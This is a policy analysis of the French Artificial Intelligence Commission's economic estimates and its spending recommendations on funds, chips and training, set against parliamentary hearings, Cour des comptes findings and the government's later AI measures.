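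They repeated Aghion and Bunel's two productivity estimates, one based on past technological revolutions and the other on Acemoglu's formula, and credited them to "we (Aghion and Bunel)". Jaravel therefore co-wrote an article defending the growth figures behind the commission's GDP estimate, but he did not produce those figures. The three called the 0.68-point estimate a lower bound because it leaves out AI's potential to speed up research, but they added that it also leaves out obstacles such as weak competition among the big technology companies. The first omission lowers the estimate and the second raises it, so it is unclear whether 0.68 points is a lower bound.

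They relied on the firm study for their claims about jobs. They wrote that the productivity effect seemed stronger than the displacement effect, even for accounting, telemarketing and secretarial work. They acknowledged small negative effects where firms used AI for administration. They argued that the main risk for workers is losing out to people at other firms that use AI, rather than being replaced by AI directly. They concluded that slowing adoption would backfire because of foreign competition, which Bunel also later stressed in Parliament.

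This argument is reasonable for exporters, but it also implies that the losses may fall on the kind of firm the study used as its comparison group.

The commentary treated headlines about companies using AI for jobs normally done by new graduates as part of an overly pessimistic story. A year later, Bunel and his colleagues at the Banque de France found that permanent hiring of young people had indeed fallen more in occupations exposed to AI. But their results don't clearly support the pessimists on total employment at firms that use AI.

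Aghion, Bunel and Jaravel worried that the large, productive firms already in the lead would gain the most from AI. They recommended stronger competition policy and better access to data and computing power so that smaller firms could adopt it too. They also called for good education open to everyone, training, and help for job seekers. Jaravel signed the piece as a professor at the London School of Economics, so it does not represent the position of the CAE, which he already headed.

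### What Jaravel has said on his own

In his own public statements, Jaravel has treated AI mainly as one of several technologies that French firms are slow to adopt. On 2 April 2025, about two weeks after taking over at the CAE, he testified under oath to a parliamentary inquiry into the obstacles to rebuilding French industry (transcript in Assemblée nationale, *Commission d'enquête visant à établir les freins à la réindustrialisation*, 2025). He told deputies that France was behind other countries in adopting AI and robots, and connected this to French pupils' declining results in international tests. In his view, weaker schooling leaves a country with fewer people who can invent things and fewer who can use other people's inventions.

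Jaravel raised the possibility of a tax credit for adopting technologies such as AI and robotics, but was lukewarm about it. France already spends €7 billion of its €10 billion innovation budget on a tax credit for research, which he said does little to change the behaviour of large groups. He warned that a credit for adopting technology would be much harder to evaluate. He preferred calls for projects, in which firms compete for subsidies, because economists can later compare the firms that won with those that lost. He said nobody had yet done this for France 2030, a €50 billion investment plan that awards 70% of its money through such calls. Comparing the two groups is essentially the method of his own research, and it might give better evidence here than in the AI study because all the firms would have applied for funding.

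His most distinctive proposal was to widen access to careers in science and innovation, the subject of his 2023 book. He suggested workshops in schools, mentoring and internships, starting as early as primary school, at a cost of about €500 million. He did not specify whether this was a yearly figure; as a single payment, it would be 1% of the France 2030 budget. He acknowledged that results would take several years. He also thought a target for the share of each generation going into science and engineering would be more useful than one for industry's share of GDP.

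Jaravel brought up education near the beginning of the hearing, as a reason why France has fallen behind, whereas in the joint commentary it comes at the end, as a way of helping workers cope with AI. The two views are compatible, but the view he gave at the hearing is much more recognisably his own.

When a deputy asked him to list his priorities at the CAE, he mentioned productivity, trade, the international monetary system, public finances, housing and health care, but not AI. He referred to two CAE notes during the hearing: a 2021 note on vulnerable supply chains, written with Isabelle Méjean, and a 2022 note on education.

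Jaravel appears to have published little or nothing on AI safety, in the sense of preventing accidents, misuse or a loss of human control over AI systems. At the hearing, he came closest to the subject when asked whether Europe regulates too much. He said that rules on social networks and AI are a political choice and can protect European values. He said they make it harder to adopt technologies such as AI but also have benefits. His only example of a benefit was from social networks.

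## The recommendations on investment, compute and training and what became of them

The costs that the French Artificial Intelligence Commission lists at the end of its report add up to €27.4 billion over five years, or nearly €5.5 billion a year, although its plan is usually quoted at €5 billion of public money a year. The total is more than fifty times the cost of the school workshops and mentoring that Jaravel proposed, which would be about €500 million.

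| Recommendation | Public cost over five years (€ million) |
|---|---|
| 13. European chips for AI | 7,700 |
| 9. Digital public services | 5,500 |
| 12. Investment in digital companies and in modernising other firms | 3,600 |
| 10. Data and AI in health care | 3,000 |
| 20. Use of AI tools across the economy | 2,600 |
| 6. AI in higher education and secondary schools | 1,200 |
| 14. Computing centres | 1,000 |
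| 11. AI tools for schools | 1,000 |
| 7. Training for people already at work | 200 |
| 8. Training for creative professions | 20 |
| The other fifteen | 1,581 |

Investment, computing centres and training (recommendations 12, 14 and 6 to 8) come to about €6 billion, less than a quarter of the total, while chips alone account for more than a quarter.

The plan's cost came up at once when the co-chairs appeared before Parliament on 26 March 2024. According to the Assemblée nationale transcript, Senator Christine Lavarde asked whether public finances could sustain it, and Senator David Ros raised newly announced cuts to research and higher education. Aghion said that France had put about €3 billion of public money into AI over eight years, so the plan meant spending more than thirteen times as much each year. He argued that public spending was due to rise by over €200 billion in five years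 anyway, and that the government only had to choose which parts should rise fastest. He also said that investment in AI would produce growth that would later repay the debt.

That last claim can be roughly tested. The French state and social security collect around 45 cents of each extra euro of GDP, so, ignoring interest, the plan would pay for itself if it added about €60 billion to GDP over all the years it had an effect. That is far less than the €250–420 billion the commission forecast for 2034 alone, but the forecast is for AI as a whole, and much of that gain might come without the plan. The commission gave no figure in its summary or its costings for the part that depends on the spending, which one would need to judge the claim.

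### The €10 billion fund

The commission based its case for more investment on a comparison with the United States. In 2022, venture capital funds put $2.8 billion into AI in France and $56.8 billion in the United States. The commission concluded that France would need at least three times as much, or $8.4–10 billion a year, to match the United States relative to the size of its economy. The multiple depends on how one measures that size. At market exchange rates, the American economy was about nine times as large as the French one, so France would need a little over twice as much. Adjusting for lower French prices raises the multiple to about three, so the commission probably made that adjustment.

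To close the gap, the commission wanted to redirect 0.1% to 0.3% of French household savings, which total about €6 trillion. This would require changes to life insurance taxation and to supplementary pensions, as well as a single European capital market, which the EU has been working on since 1999.

Because these measures would be slow, the commission also proposed creating a "France & AI" fund by the end of 2024, with €3 billion from the state and €7 billion from large companies. Aghion told Parliament that France, unlike the United States, has no big pension funds to supply such money. The fund would invest in other funds, buy stakes in companies alongside other investors, and lend to firms modernising their computer systems. The commission suggested that 250 large companies could each contribute about €25 million, for a total of about €6.25 billion, a little short of the €7 billion target.

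Even a full €10 billion would have covered less than two years of the annual shortfall the commission had calculated. The deputy Alexandre Sabatou asked whether the plan's €25 billion could do much against the American giants when OpenAI alone was worth over €100 billion. Aghion answered that public money would draw in private money, as it had when France built its railways, and that countries which stayed out of earlier technological revolutions had fallen behind. His answer is a good argument for investing something, but it doesn't show that the amount was large enough to matter.

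The fund seems never to have been created. *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), a review by the Cour des comptes, the national audit office, lists the programmes in the strategy's 2023–2025 phase, and none resembles the fund. Private investment had not tripled either. French AI start-ups raised nearly €2 billion in 2024, less than the 2022 figure the commission used as its baseline, although the two figures may not cover the same deals.

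ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-manufacturing machines, invested €1.3 billion in Mistral in 2025. The deputy Antoine Valentin overlooked this when he complained in July 2026 that Mistral's main investors were not European (Valentin, in *Stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle*, a written question to the government). The commission had hoped for this kind of corporate investment, but from 250 French companies.

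### 30,000 chips

The commission did not think that all AI used in France had to run on French machines. It worried about sensitive uses such as tax, health and justice, about depending on foreign suppliers in a crisis, and about the effect of imported computing services on the trade balance. It proposed that by 2026 France should have enough private computing power for three kinds of company, measured in H100s, then the latest AI chip from the American firm Nvidia:

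- 5 companies building large general-purpose models: 5 × 2,000 = 10,000 chips
- 50 companies adapting such models to a field: 50 × 200 = 10,000 chips
- 1,000 companies only using them: 1,000 × 10 = 10,000 chips

These 30,000 chips would draw 21 megawatts and use about as much electricity in a year as 50,000 people.

The target was soon out of date. The commission allowed 1,000 chips for training a new model and another 1,000 for running it. Four months after the report came out, Meta released the largest version of Llama 3.1, which it had trained on more than 16,000 H100s. Five French companies working at that scale would need 80,000 chips for training alone. The commission had warned that its figures were short-term projections and excluded the needs of a digital giant, but its estimate of what a leading model would soon require was still too low by more than a factor of ten.

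It proposed several ways to get the chips. French and other European companies would place a joint order to secure supplies during a shortage. The state would also invite companies to build data centres, help them connect to the grid and guarantee that someone would use the capacity. That guarantee would cost little unless there were too few customers, in which case the state would pay for idle machines. Companies renting computing power for research and development would get a tax credit if the data centre was in France. The aim was more to attract data centres there than to make computing cheaper.

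France has since pursued the same goal mainly with private money. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of investment in AI in France, most of it from private and foreign investors and meant for data centres. One project, a campus financed by the United Arab Emirates, could reach one gigawatt, nearly fifty times the commission's 21 megawatts. These investments are still promises, spread over many years. Foreign ownership is consistent with the commission's plan, which was open to non-European suppliers, but it does little for independence, which was half the reason for the recommendation. Valentin put three American companies' share of the European cloud market at about 70% in 2025.

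Public computing power has grown too. The Cour des comptes counts the extension of the Jean Zay supercomputer and the investment in a much larger one, Alice Recoque, among the strategy's successes. The commission had asked for this, but European plans for the larger machine were already under way when it reported. The Cour now wants new forms of partnership between the state and companies to finance and run such machines, with access for all users.

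The tax credit appears not to have been adopted. Creating one normally takes an article in a budget law, and *Tous les politiques aiment parler d'IA* (Boero, 2026) reported that the budget bill for 2027 devotes no article to AI. The Cour's list of programmes includes neither the guarantee of use nor the joint order. The closest measure to the joint order is the European Commission's promise, also made at the Paris summit, to mobilise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for very large computing centres.

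The recommendation on chips was the most expensive and the least convincing. Sabatou pointed out that Europe made only 6% of the world's semiconductors and that Nvidia had spent 7.4 billion on research and development in 2023. The commission's whole chip budget for five years was €7.7 billion. The commission suggested supporting chips for running models and for use inside devices, rather than competing with Nvidia's existing products, and Aghion told Parliament that Europe should aim for the next generations of semiconductors. That makes more sense, but Nvidia is working on those too. In 2025 the Cour called for a "realistic" ambition on components.

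### 81,000 posts a year

For training, the commission began with job advertisements. In France, 0.35% of online job offers asked for AI skills, and the number of such offers had grown by about 45% between 2019 and 2022. Four more three-year periods of the same growth would bring the share in 2034 to:

0.35% × 1.45⁴ ≈ 1.5%

About 69% of the job offers were in IT and other specialised sectors, where people develop AI, and 31% were in sectors that use it. Splitting the 1.5% this way gives about 1% of all vacancies for development and 0.5% for deployment, which the commission translated into 56,000 and 25,000 posts a year. Specialised AI courses had 16,687 places in 2021, so the commission wanted at least three times as many.

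The result depends almost entirely on growth compounding for twelve years. If the share rose by the same amount every three years, it would reach only about 0.8%, and the number of posts would fall from 81,000 to about 41,000. A vacancy also doesn't necessarily require a new graduate, because a programmer who changes companies leaves a vacancy without adding to the demand for programmers. Insee has since reported falling employment in computer programming, though demand for AI specialists may be holding up better than demand for programmers generally. The case for more places is sound, but the figure of 56,000 is much too precise for the evidence behind it.

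Recommendation 6 would bring AI into all higher education courses, with combinations such as law and AI or biology and AI, and introduce secondary school pupils to it. Recommendation 7 covers people already at work. Recommendation 8 covers the creative professions, where the commission saw AI already replacing some translators and voice artists. The need for training was also the main lesson the commission drew from its public consultation.

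The commission set aside only €200 million over five years for workers, or about €7 for each person employed in France. It mentioned elsewhere in the chapter that the postal group La Poste had a training budget of €500 million over five years for its own staff. The commission argued that companies have their own reasons to train people, and that the state should mostly map needs, make the courses on offer easier to understand and help jobseekers. This argument is reasonable for large employers but less convincing for the workers with few qualifications whom Senator Pascale Gruny asked about at the hearing. Aghion answered her by praising Denmark, which spends far more than €7 per worker on a system that combines a flexible labour market with support and retraining for people who lose their jobs.

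The government's main training programmes date from 2021, before the commission existed, and the commission wanted to extend them. Cour des comptes figures show that the money was spent slowly. "Committed" means the state has signed for the spending, and "paid" means the money has left its accounts.

| Programme (€ million, to 30 June 2025) | Planned | Committed | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI clusters (nine centres of research and teaching) | 360 | 360 | 61 |
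| Skills and jobs of the future | 200 | 89 | 44 |
| All of the 2023–2025 strategy | 1,055 | 830 | 289 |

The government had cut the clusters' original budget of €450 million and shortened their contracts from seven years to five. It made the first commitments only at the end of 2024, two years after the universities had applied. One cause of delay is that the prime minister must approve any investment above €15 million, which takes several months.

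The Cour concluded that France was still behind in adapting courses and workplace training to AI, and had yet to design the necessary work in schools and universities. In the strategy's first phase, from 2018 to 2022, the state planned to spend €128 million on higher education below the doctorate but spent none of it. The official target is now 400,000 people with an AI degree or certificate by 2030, up from 50,000 in 2025. That would be an average increase of 70,000 a year, close to the commission's 81,000 posts, but a certificate can involve much less training than a degree.

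### Severe risks and the environment

The counter-report *IA : nos craintes pour la France* accuses the commission of passing over experts' warnings about severe risks. The commission did mention one, the 2023 statement that called reducing the risk of human extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. But it did not discuss the signatories' reasons, and its footnote cites a different text, an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models.

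The commission replied to such fears that no AI could yet surpass people at every task, and that threats to humanity were "still hypothetical and may never materialize". It argued that France could not base its whole approach to AI on these threats, but that they did call for vigilance, so the country should be able to test the most advanced systems. In a later chapter, it told readers to prepare for machines that outdo people in a great many areas, but expected this to happen gradually.

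So the accusation is partly fair. The commission noted the warnings but answered them by describing AI as it was in early 2024, which is little guide to later systems. The proposed budget also supports the accusation. Building capacity to evaluate AI would get €15 million over five years, about 0.05% of the plan, although international governance would get another €300 million. The state has since created Inesia, an institute for AI evaluation and security, which appears in the Cour's list of funded programmes.

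Senator Ghislaine Senée asked whether anyone had checked the projected growth of AI against France's limits on energy, water and rare earths. Bouverot, one of the co-chairs, said that the commission regretted not having dealt better with the environment and that there was little data on it. Aghion, the other co-chair, thought the subject needed its own report.

### The third phase and the €655 million

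The commission wanted a new national strategy by mid-2024. Macron announced one in February 2025, as the third phase of the existing strategy. The government's presentation of it, Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle's *Faire de France une puissance de l'IA* (2025), says the second phase made it possible for AI to spread through the economy. The Cour, however, found that the expected acceleration had not happened and that the programme meant to help companies adopt AI had received €10 million, or 1% of the budget. The commission had asked for €2.6 billion for this purpose.

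In July 2025 the government turned to ordinary companies with the *Osez l'IA* ("Dare to use AI") plan, having observed that many don't see what AI is for or where to begin. The plan relies on local "ambassadors" to show owners what AI could do for them. According to a 2026 Sénat report, small and medium-sized firms are taking up AI quickly, but there is resistance in 32% of small businesses. It would be hard to attribute either result to the ambassadors so soon.

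Steering the strategy was also a problem. The Cour wanted a dedicated secretariat by the end of 2025 and a broader strategy by February 2026. According to Valentin, the post of national coordinator for AI was empty from July 2025 to March 2026, so it was vacant at both deadlines. He attributed this to the Cour, but its report came out in November 2025 and cannot have covered the whole period. He also quoted the Cour's criticism of training as if it applied to the entire strategy, when the sentence is about 2018–2022. The Cour judged the later years similarly, so this second error hardly weakens his case.

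According to the Cour, the state paid out €289 million under the strategy from the start of 2023 to June 2025, or about €116 million a year, whereas the commission had asked for €5 billion a year. This comparison is rough and understates the state's effort, because other parts of France 2030 also finance AI. Including those, the state had committed €3.4 billion by the end of 2024, but that total covers several years and some of it predates the commission.

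On 16 June 2026, Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu announced another €655 million for infrastructure, computing power, research and companies (Xinhua, *Le gouvernement français annonce 655 millions d'euros supplémentaires pour l'IA*, 2026). That is about an eighth of what the commission wanted the state to spend each year. He also promised an AI assistant for a million civil servants (franceinfo, *La France va investir 655 millions d'euros supplémentaires*, 2026), which fits the commission's recommendation on public services.

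In October, Boero could not clearly find the €655 million in the 2027 budget bill. This may be because Lecornu placed the money within France 2030, and the government had already moved funds around inside that plan in 2023. If it did so again, the €655 million is reallocated from money France had already set aside, rather than new funding.
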